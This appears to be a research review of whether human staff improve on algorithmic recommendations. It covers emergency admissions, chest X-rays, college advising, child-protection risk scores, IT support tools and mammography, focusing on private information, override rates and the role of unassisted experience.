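| Doctors admitted only the patient who did not need it | 1 | Two errors removed |

Only the last ten pairs provide evidence. If the doctors had no extra information, each pair would be a coin toss, and the chance of getting at least nine right would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The hospital could reasonably conclude that its doctors knew something the score left out.

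Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for such patients, which combines nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

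| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those who needed it | Sent home, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than any of these rules, but they passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 provided evidence, and the doctors chose correctly in 42 of them. Fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles did as well. Doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. The result holds however much worse a missed bleed is than a needless admission, because each swap adds or removes one error of each kind.

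The doctors passed the test, but their extra information improved accuracy only slightly. Random swapping would produce 44 errors on average in those 44 pairs, and the doctors made four. That is 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points of accuracy. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have raised accuracy by 11 points, because the doctors admitted so many people who turned out not to need it. But by the rounded figures in the table, this rule would have wrongly sent home one more patient for very roughly every 13 needless admissions it avoided, and a hospital might consider that a bad trade.

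The test also treats each decision as a forecast that has no effect on the outcome, but admitting a patient to hospital can change what happens to them. Whether doctors have private information depends on which inputs the score uses. If the hospital added blood thinner use to the score, the doctors might lose part of their advantage.

### Real information that changes little

Pairing works poorly for data such as X-rays, because no two images are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot tell apart, meaning that within each group, the predictions of each algorithm in the set have almost no correlation with the true outcomes. The paper then tests whether human judgements still correlate with the outcomes within a group.

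They applied this to eight leading algorithms and three radiologists, who looked for a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for every patient in a group of 148, about 30% of the 500, and the radiologists recognised some of the false alarms. They had seen only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the same images differently, not from having extra information.

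Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group. They measure performance with a form of correlation that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer for every patient. The radiologists compare less favourably when judged by the number of correct decisions. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition.

| | False alarms corrected | Real cases missed | Net change in correct decisions |
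|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | +1 |

A hospital that let these radiologists overrule the algorithms in this group would have gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, it would have been worse off with any of them. Alur and colleagues recommend instead feeding the radiologists' opinions into a statistical model that learns how much weight to give each one. They prove that this improves predictions whenever human judgement correlates with the outcome within a group.

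A better prediction may not change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like these measure the wrong thing, because an organisation benefits from human knowledge only when it would change what the organisation does. For each case, they take the best action given the person's information and calculate how much better it is than the action the system would have chosen alone. They call this difference *boundary regret* and prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person.

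Suppose a system estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of needing admission, and a doctor's examination will change the estimate to either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should admit anyone whose chance is above 50%. Without the examination, it would send every such patient home and be wrong about 40 in 100. With the examination, it would admit those at 60% and make 30 mistakes, so the doctor's information prevents ten. But if a missed illness is five times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose chance is above one in six. It should then admit these patients whatever the doctor finds, so the examination does not improve the decision, even though it is as informative as before.

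Shah and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays from the collection that Alur and colleagues had used. They studied 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. When missed illnesses and false alarms counted equally, radiologists who improved the model's predictions more also tended to improve decisions more, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a missed illness counted five times as much, the correlation disappeared. When a false alarm counted five times as much, the radiologist's opinion had any value for decisions in only seven of the 25 combinations. In 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most strongly, the radiologist's opinion would not have changed the best action.

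This weakens arguments for discretion that rest only on evidence that staff know more. It also suggests sending cases for human review when the system's estimate is close to the point at which the decision changes. The calculated values are upper limits, however, because they can be reached only if someone correctly combines the person's information with the system's estimate.

### College advisers

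Staff in many organisations do more than predict. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of doing badly, and advisers met the students and decided how to help. In a randomised trial, this programme increased the graduation rate after six years by 7% compared with ordinary advising, but the trial did not separate the software's contribution from the advisers'. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the advisers' contribution by adapting the pairing test to records of their 3,507 meetings with 424 students.

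Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar characteristics at enrolment, such as school grades and family finances. They then swapped the advisers' actions within each pair and checked whether the real actions predicted grades or continued enrolment better than the swapped ones. The real actions were better predictors for five of the 20 kinds of action, including recommending a timetable and drawing up a degree plan. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions on record, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions may have drawn on knowledge that an algorithm would lack.

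That estimate counts every action of a successful kind, including any that an adviser took without special knowledge. The test is also harder to interpret here than in the emergency department, because advice is supposed to change the outcome. If advisers gave useful help at random, the students who received it would still do better than their matched partners, so the help would pass the test. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no one can determine from records of inputs, actions and outcomes whether advisers gave the right help to the right students.

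Three of the five kinds of action predicted lower grades, including advising students about problems with progress towards their degree. This advice may have done harm, but it is more likely that advisers had noticed which students were in trouble. The link between timetable recommendations and continued enrolment may not be causal either, since students who already plan to return are more likely to ask about next term's classes.

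The advisers' notes provide better evidence of private information. They mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that would not appear in administrative data. In one case, an adviser learned that a medical condition kept a student from walking long distances, and helped the student choose classes in nearby rooms.

None of this shows that advisers improved on the software's recommendations. The researchers had no record of the risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser had departed from one. They also matched students on facts from enrolment, so an adviser who reacted only to last term's grades could pass the test, even though software could use those grades too.

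### Having information and using it well

People who know something useful still have to decide how far to depart from the recommendation. The better bail judges saw the same reports as the weaker ones but made better use of details the algorithm left out. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people make their own forecast and then average it with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything extra, which can waste what they know.

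The invented figures below show the result for someone who always goes halfway.

| | Algorithm's forecast | Person's forecast | Average of the two | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product, no extra knowledge | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Product with a promotion unknown to the algorithm | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |

The average is 10 too high for the ordinary product, where the person should have accepted the algorithm's forecast, and 20 too low for the promoted product, where the person was right. Telling staff to trust the system more would improve the first forecast but worsen the second, and telling them to trust it less would do the opposite.

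In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products while able to see the algorithm's predictions. They deferred to the algorithm too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not, largely as Balakrishnan and colleagues had expected. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The researchers tested two remedies. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced error by 25%. In another experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. People can use either remedy without understanding how the algorithm works, but they need to know what it already takes into account, which may be harder to establish in a workplace than in an experiment.

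Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose a similar change to the question that an organisation asks its staff. It would ask how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that the algorithm does not use, rather than asking for a complete forecast. In the table, the right answers would be zero for the ordinary product and 40 for the promoted one. Ibrahim and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions, because a complete forecast also includes the person's random errors about everything that the algorithm already handles.

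Overlapping information causes a further problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who imperfectly combine private information with an AI's recommendation, with particular attention to *correlation neglect*, which is treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. For example, a caseworker may judge a family dangerous because of an old report that also raised the family's risk score. Anyone who takes the score as confirmation of the caseworker's judgment counts that report twice.

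### Two randomised trials in child protection

Child protection workers may know something useful that a risk score misses, because they hear the current allegation and many scores use only past records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a 17-month trial in a large Colorado county, in which the households of 4,681 children were randomly assigned to have a risk score available or not. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. The score was similar to Allegheny County's and predicted removal from home. Workers could ignore it, but they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

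Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also reduced an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index, and its result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The total number of investigations did not rise, but workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy.

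Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so workers did not do this by following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers who had the score paid more attention to the family's structure and to recent changes in its circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved them from piecing together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation.

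They also suggest that workers were judging something different from what the algorithm predicts. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, whereas an agency with limited staff needs to know how much an investigation would help. A family with a long record may have a high score even though the agency has already done what it can, while a sudden change in a family with a lower score may call for a visit. If workers can recognise such cases, they have a reason to override even an accurate prediction.

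*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, made little difference for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

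Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, so they are good evidence for giving staff the score. Neither trial had a group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so neither shows experimentally that people did better than the system would have done by itself. In Northampton County, the gains could have come entirely from information in the score, because supervisors acted more often on the highest-ranked cases.

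Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated limits on how well it could have performed. They also tested whether workers should have relied on it slightly more. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, both in protecting children and in avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. This is the most direct support from child protection for the claim that staff can improve on the decisions of a working system. But it rests on estimates, whereas the 21% fall in injury admissions comes from random assignment. It also gives no reason to think that workers without the score would do better than the algorithm.

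### Why caseworkers departed from the scores

The transcripts that Wildeman and co-authors studied show what staff thought the system was missing. They come from a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado, and cover 207 reports discussed at 41 meetings. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Teams with access to the score were supposed to form a first view before looking at it.

Some caseworkers objected to how the scores treated a family's history. They said the score would be too low for a family with no record, however serious the new allegation, and too high for a family whose problems were old. When one team discussed a child who had been hurt in a fight with their mother, a caseworker said the score would have been 1 if the family had had no earlier record, because the injury itself did not count towards it. Another team closed a report with a score of 19 on the grounds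 that the agency had already investigated the concerns behind it.

Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular risk factors, especially alcohol. They gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it put the child in danger, for instance by leading the parent to drive drunk with the child in the car. They also pointed to context that they had and the tool lacked, such as whether the person making the report was likely to be reliable, whether a social worker was already helping the family, and whether the child still stayed overnight with the parent who had the troubling record.

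Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use the current report and staff who had read it knew more. Others were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers did not know how much weight it gave to alcohol, and they sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Telling them clearly which facts the tool used, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with their participants, would at least have prevented the mistake about criminal records.

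The caseworkers also raised objections selectively. Every score leaves out the current allegation, but Wildeman and co-authors never saw a team question a score that matched its decision. This suggests staff sometimes used the tool's limitations to defend a conclusion they had already reached.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse in which nobody could say whether a child's cuts were accidental. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to argue that the uncertainty was a reason to investigate. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass on new allegations of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already looking into the family. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

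The transcripts record the caseworkers' reasons but not what later happened to the children, so they cannot show how often the caseworkers were right. The timing of the score may partly explain why it had more influence in Grimon and Mills's trial. Teams there saw it after hearing the allegation but before they had finished deliberating, whereas teams in Douglas County had already formed a view by the time they saw it. The two counties also differed in other ways, including how long their staff had been using the tool.

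These caseworkers had some information that the tool lacked only because of how its developers had built it. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the text of new reports never reached the servers that calculated the scores. Wildeman and co-authors point out that newer AI tools can analyse written allegations and family circumstances, but leave open how caseworkers would respond to them. A county that adopted such a tool could test whether its staff still knew anything the tool did not by repeating Alur and colleagues' test with pairs of families whose written reports, as well as their records, were similar.

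## Whether experience of deciding without the system makes overrides better

Private information improves a decision only if the person deciding recognises what it means. People may learn to do that by making the same decision many times without a recommendation. This conjecture began with the Allegheny hotline, where many of the screeners who coped with the incorrect scores had learned the job before the tool arrived. If it is right, discretion will become less valuable as those screeners leave, because their replacements will all have trained with the system.

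### Why practice without the system might help

A screener working without a score has to find the relevant entries in a family's records and work out what they mean together. Someone who has done this hundreds of times can do it again when a score looks odd, and may do it from habit even when the score looks normal. They also form their own view of the case, which they can compare with the recommendation. Long practice also exposes people to unusual cases, including some that a system handles badly.

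*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes several jobs in which experience produces this sort of skill. Fire commanders with more than a decade of practice could often tell how a fire would spread or when a house was about to collapse. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified a range of signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

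A system trained only on published signs would miss some of what those nurses saw, and a nurse who had learned the job by waiting for the system's alarm might miss it too.

### When practice teaches little

Kahneman spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed that two conditions determine whether an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be predictable enough to learn from, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s.

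Many of the decisions where organisations allow overrides meet these conditions poorly. A judge who detains defendants with out-of-state addresses never sees how many would have come back to court if released. A screener who closes a report may hear nothing more about the family unless someone calls again. After ten years of such work, people might know how their colleagues usually decide but not which decisions were right.

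People cannot tell from their confidence whether they have learned anything. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as sure as before that he understood each new candidate.

Even people who have learned the right signs may use them inconsistently, as the aluminium retailer's salespeople did when setting prices. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar result for 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. Statistical models of the clinicians' judgements were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians were.

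Experience can also make people less willing to take good advice. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) reviews several examples. In one experiment, national security professionals gave less weight than laypeople to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. In another, people who knew a lot about baseball used a helpful decision rule less than people who knew less, and made worse judgements as a result. A study of grant reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

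Experience might raise *h*, the share of wrong recommendations that people override, but it might also raise *f*, the share of right ones they override. It improves decisions only if the first effect outweighs the second.

### Separating three kinds of experience

Unassisted experience is easy to confuse with seniority (total time in the job) and with experience of using the system. All three could affect overrides, but for different reasons. Seniority brings general knowledge and perhaps more authority to disagree with a recommendation. Experience of using the system may teach people where it tends to fail, which they cannot learn before it is introduced.

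Researchers can rarely separate the effect of unassisted experience from that of total experience using one office's records, because total experience is the sum of time without the system and time with it. Suppose an office introduced a system at the start of 2016. By the start of 2020, everyone who joined before the launch and stayed has used it for four years, so any difference in their unassisted experience equals the difference in their total experience. Newer staff have no unassisted experience, but they also have less total experience.

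One way round this is to compare people with equal total experience at different dates. Someone with three years in the job at the start of 2017 had spent two of them without the system, while someone with three years in the job at the start of 2020 had spent none. But by 2020 the system, the cases and the other staff might all have changed.

### Senior and junior screeners at the hotline

The most direct test comes from the Allegheny hotline. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 that staff could choose whether to investigate. Chouldechova also co-wrote the two earlier papers on the wrong scores.

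The researchers divided the hotline's 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300 reports. The remaining 49 counted as temporary staff, whom the county hired to help with the workload. The average displayed score was about 13 in all three groups, so by that measure no group handled noticeably riskier families.

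Senior screeners investigated reports more often than juniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor, and their estimates imply that the gap in investigation rates was about 6 percentage points at a score of 13.

Juniors also followed the score slightly more closely. The share of reports they investigated rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each additional point on the score, compared with about 0.8 percentage points for seniors.

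The difference could mean that people who had learned the job without the score relied on it less, but it is small and has other possible explanations. The gap between the groups was widest for low-scoring reports, so seniors may just have been more reluctant to close a report, whatever its score. Some supervisors said they gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, and the score might not reflect that complexity. The temporary staff also followed the score no more closely than the seniors did, at 0.7 points per score point.

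Following the score more closely isn't necessarily worse. To test whether experience of deciding without the system helps people resist wrong recommendations, the researchers examined the period when some of the displayed scores were wrong.

### How the groups handled wrong scores

For reports up to July 2018, Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed score and the corrected one. Within each group of screeners, they compared reports whose displayed score was wrong with reports for which the same score was correct, again adjusting for the features of the case. If screeners were making up for the errors, they should have investigated more often when the displayed score was too low and less often when it was too high.

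| Type of report | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, score too low | +13.8 | +14.8 | +14.0 |
| Not flagged, score too high | −2.0 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| Flagged, score too low | +5.7 | +1.9 | +6.3 |
| Flagged, score too high | −5.2 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

*Difference in the rate of investigation, in percentage points, compared with reports displaying the same score accurately.*

The clearest result is for unflagged reports whose scores were too low. All three groups investigated these about 14 points more often, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.91). The conjecture predicts that seniors would do better than juniors, but the juniors' figure was slightly higher.

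A result like this can mean either that there is no difference or that the data are too sparse to reveal one. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, help to tell these apart. They are 1.45 points for seniors and 1.97 for juniors. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(1.45² + 1.97²) ≈ 2.4 points

The seniors' estimated advantage is −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.8 to +3.8. This excludes an advantage of more than about 4 points, a little over a quarter of the average response, but not a smaller one. The limit is approximate because standard errors based on a few dozen screeners can be too small.

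Accounting for the juniors' lower starting point does not reveal an advantage for seniors. When Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the analysis using odds, a score that was too low multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 3.0 for seniors, 3.9 for juniors and 3.6 for temporary staff.

The evidence on scores that were too high is much less conclusive. For unflagged reports, seniors reduced their investigations by 2.0 points while juniors increased theirs by 1.7. The same calculation gives seniors an estimated advantage of 3.7 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to +8.9. That range includes both no advantage and one large enough to matter to many families.

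A supervisor made the final decision to close a flagged report. When the score was too high, the rate of investigation fell by 5.2 points for reports handled by senior screeners, but did not fall for those handled by the other two groups. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may have been better at explaining to a supervisor why a report did not need an investigation. If so, their experience helped them persuade supervisors as well as judge cases.

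However, this part of the analysis covers only 1,494 reports, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). The interval for the seniors' advantage over juniors runs from about −2.5 to +16.3 points. Closing a flagged report with an inflated score was also not necessarily the right decision, because the correct score may still have warranted a flag, for instance if it was 18 and the screener saw 20.

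### Why juniors might have done as well

Equal results do not prove that unassisted experience is useless, because juniors at the hotline practised much of the unassisted task every day, even though they had never worked without the tool. Screeners took the call, consulted the records and entered the details of the report before the score appeared. The whole process usually took 25 to 35 minutes. Newcomers would get less of this practice in a workplace where the recommendation comes first.

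Juniors could also have learned from the seniors they worked alongside. Other research shows that people can pass on this kind of knowledge. Allen and Choudhury describe an experiment in which novices used an algorithm to search for earlier inventions relevant to a patent application. Only those who had access to the knowledge of expert patent examiners could make good use of the algorithm's results. In the neonatal unit, researchers created a training programme for new nurses from the signs that experienced nurses had noticed.

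If the same thing happened at the hotline, the comparison would understate the value of unassisted experience. Staff who learned to read the records before the tool arrived could have taught those hired later, and the two groups would then perform equally well. A difference might appear only after the last of the original screeners had left. Cheng and Chouldechova did not test this, but they recommend that agencies introducing such tools find ways to preserve what experienced staff know.

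Unlike the false zeros, some errors do not show up in the records, and unassisted experience might help more with those. The test also covers less than two years of the juniors' careers, so it cannot show how people perform after ten years with a system.

The comparison doesn't show which group made better decisions, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children had come to harm. They describe their subject as patterns in decisions rather than the quality of those decisions. Seniors might have investigated more families because they recognised danger that juniors missed, or because they were too cautious. The groups also didn't cleanly separate people with unassisted experience from people without it, since the temporary group could include people who had worked at the hotline before the launch but had handled too few reports to count as senior.

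### Ability and aversion among IT workers

Allen and Choudhury had a clearer measure of success. They studied an experiment at a large Indian technology company in which 153 IT support workers tried to resolve requests for help, known as tickets. The company had more than 7,000 sets of written instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool read each ticket and listed the sets most likely to solve it. After the worker chose one and checked the settings, the tool carried out the instructions.

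Each worker had four hours to resolve eight tickets. These were usually four problems presented twice with small changes, once to solve with the tool and once by hand. Nobody had used the tool before, apart from an hour of training, so differences in years of IT experience were differences in experience without it. This avoids part of the confounding at the hotline.

Allen and Choudhury expected experience to have two opposing effects. It would make people better at judging the tool's suggestions, with each additional year adding less than the one before, but it would also make them more averse to accepting those suggestions. They therefore expected people with moderate experience to gain the most from the tool.

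| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved, all tickets | Effect when each problem appeared for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | −21 points | −29 points |
| More than 3, up to 6 | +16 points | −1 point |
| More than 6, up to 9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| More than 9 | −5 points | +5 points |

The results broadly follow this pattern. The least experienced workers did worse with the tool than by hand, those with seven to nine years of experience did better, and the difference for the most experienced was not statistically significant. The gain for those with four to six years is less certain because it disappears when the analysis includes only the first appearance of each problem.

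Allen and Choudhury also recorded whether the tool's top suggestion was right, so *h* and *f* can be estimated for the workers as a whole. The top suggestion was right for 90% of tickets. Workers rejected about 16% of the right suggestions and replaced about 37% of the wrong ones with the right instructions. They chose the right instructions for 80% of tickets, so they would have done better on this step by always accepting the top suggestion. With a tool this accurate, overrides improve accuracy only if workers correct wrong suggestions at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. These workers corrected wrong suggestions at only a little over twice that rate.

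Both the least and the most experienced workers tended to reject good suggestions, apparently for different reasons. They usually did so by setting the ticket aside to resolve by hand later. The tickets that inexperienced workers set aside took colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than those the inexperienced workers attempted, while the tickets that highly experienced workers set aside were no harder than the rest. Among attempted tickets, success with the tool tended to rise steadily with experience.

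The interviews supported this account. Inexperienced workers said they could not tell whether a suggestion was right. Experienced workers said they understood how the company's systems depended on each other and did not want to run a solution "blindly". They also expected to take the blame if a key server went down, and one thought an inexperienced colleague would never consider that risk.

Their caution may have been more reasonable than the results suggest. The experiment counted tickets that workers set aside as failures, but in ordinary work someone would have resolved them by hand. If a wrong solution can stop a server, spending a few extra minutes to avoid one may be sensible even when the tool is right nine times out of ten. The experiment didn't measure the damage from wrong solutions or the benefit of preventing it.

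The experiment has other limits as evidence about overrides. The company gave different problems to workers at different grades, although the pattern also appeared within the middle grade. The main result measures how much each group gained from having the tool, not how well it detected the tool's errors. Nobody had trained with the tool, so the experiment compares people with more and less unassisted experience, rather than people with and without any.

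### Experienced readers of medical images

Experiments that deliberately include wrong recommendations measure more directly how well people resist them, and several in medical imaging compare readers at different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for all three levels of experience in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Share of suggestions that must be wrong for the reader to improve on them |
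|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the arithmetic of overriding to the first two. All three groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, but the very experienced readers corrected far more of the wrong ones. Moderately experienced readers did only slightly better than beginners. Unlike among the IT workers, experience here seems to have made people better at telling good advice from bad without making them reject more good advice.

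If the very experienced radiologists had behaved the same way with any system that was wrong less than 28% of the time, they would still have lowered its accuracy. They might have behaved differently, though, because the researchers had deliberately built up their trust in the product.

A smaller experiment found that an AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working without it, but only 7 when working with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group,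 one or two unusually careful people could have produced much of the difference.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound staff, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The review notes that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

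Together, these experiments make it likely that experience reading images offers some protection against wrong recommendations. They do not show that this experience has to come from working without AI. The very experienced readers had spent more time on the task, but they were also people who had stayed in the profession, and they may differ from those who left. A radiologist who had read as many images with AI from the start might resist wrong recommendations equally well, or much less well.

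### Skill at the task and resistance to errors

Years in a job are only a rough guide to skill. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) measured skill itself before testing how people responded to wrong suggestions. The 18 participants all had medical training, and 14 were still medical students. They labeled the symptoms, drugs and procedures mentioned in doctors' notes, using a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

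In the first stage, participants found the relevant words themselves, and some received a list of possible labels for each. In the second stage, most also received notes in which software had already marked and labelled many of the words. Some of these labels were wrong. For example, for a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested a label meaning mental perseverance, and ten participants accepted it.

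The typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, but one accepted only 8% despite a below-average score in the first stage, and another accepted 58% after scoring above average. Participants also became less likely to mark words that the software had missed, and the size of this decline was not clearly related to their earlier performance. They did not notice the decline, and all of them said that the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining words.

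In this experiment, being good at the task did not protect people from wrong suggestions. Skill might matter more in a group with a wider range of ability, or where mistakes have consequences. The experiment also divided 18 people among several versions of the software, so it could have been too small to detect a moderate relationship between skill and resistance to wrong suggestions.

The first stage suggests that experience with a system matters too. Participants learned which terms the software usually failed on, and when the right label was missing for one of these, they searched for it more than 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the right label from some terms the software normally handled well, participants searched only 73% of the time, and found the right answer much less often than people using the unaltered software. Learning the system's usual weaknesses left them more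 exposed to a new one. A fault in a system that normally works, like the false zeros at the hotline, is an error of this kind.

General knowledge of how such systems work may also help people resist wrong recommendations. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals and to judge which of two crowds was larger. When the recommendation was wrong, people who saw it were about 36 percentage points less accurate than people who answered without one. The 19 participants who knew most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most of the other groups, although they were no better at the tasks unaided.

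As far as the experiment shows, none of these 19 people had special experience of identifying animals or counting crowds. If their advantage is real, teaching staff how predictions go wrong might provide some of the benefit that people attribute to experience of deciding without the system. But people who know machine learning may differ from others in many other ways, and the researchers did not assign anyone to learn it.

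### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A stronger test would randomly assign newcomers, at one organisation or several, to train with or without the system. Both groups would work through the same number of cases with the same teachers and feedback. Random assignment would make it unlikely that one group was more talented or committed than the other, and equal practice would rule out seniority as an explanation.

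The group that trained without the system would then need time to get used to it, or the researchers could mistake unfamiliarity with the screen for a difference in judgement. Both groups would then decide cases they had not seen before, with some wrong recommendations planted among right ones. Researchers could not plant wrong recommendations in live cases involving families or defendants, but they could use old cases whose outcomes they knew.

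The test would need to include several kinds of error. Some recommendations should contradict the records, as the false zeros did. Others should follow from a correct reading of the records but be wrong because of an unusual circumstance that appears only in the account of the case. Some should be too severe and others too lenient, because the hotline data allow for the largest advantage from experience where scores were too high.

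*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But a trainee might have made the same mistake without any suggestion. Researchers could measure how often that happens by showing some participants each case without a recommendation, as Suresh and colleagues did with their questions.

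The researchers would also have to count how often people rejected right recommendations. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. People trained with it override 50% of its wrong recommendations and 3% of its right ones, and people trained without it override 60% and 5%. The second group corrects 30 errors instead of 25, but it also makes about 48 new ones instead of 29. If the researchers counted only the planted errors, training without the system would look better even though it led to worse decisions overall.

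Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the two groups would catch 50% and 60% of wrong recommendations, each person sees 20 of them, and people within a group typically differ from its average by about 15 percentage points. The researchers would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly seven times as many newcomers as the Allegheny hotline had junior screeners. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, as might happen with a good system, each person would have to decide 400 cases. At the hotline's pace of about half an hour per case, that would take each person 200 hours, so the researchers would have to shorten the cases or make errors more common than they are in practice.

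A third group could train with the system but record a decision before seeing each recommendation, much as the hotline's screeners took the call and read the records before the score appeared. If this group caught as many errors as the people who trained without the system, the benefit would come from practice in forming an independent judgement, which newcomers could get with the system still on. If it caught fewer, the case for a period of training without any recommendations would be stronger.

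## Whether the ability to override lasts once the system is in daily use

Allegheny's junior screeners made up for wrong scores about as well as the seniors did, but they worked alongside colleagues who had learned the job without the tool. Such colleagues eventually leave any organisation. If an office replaces 15% of its staff each year and everyone is equally likely to leave, 44% of the staff from before the system arrived will remain after five years, and 20% after ten.

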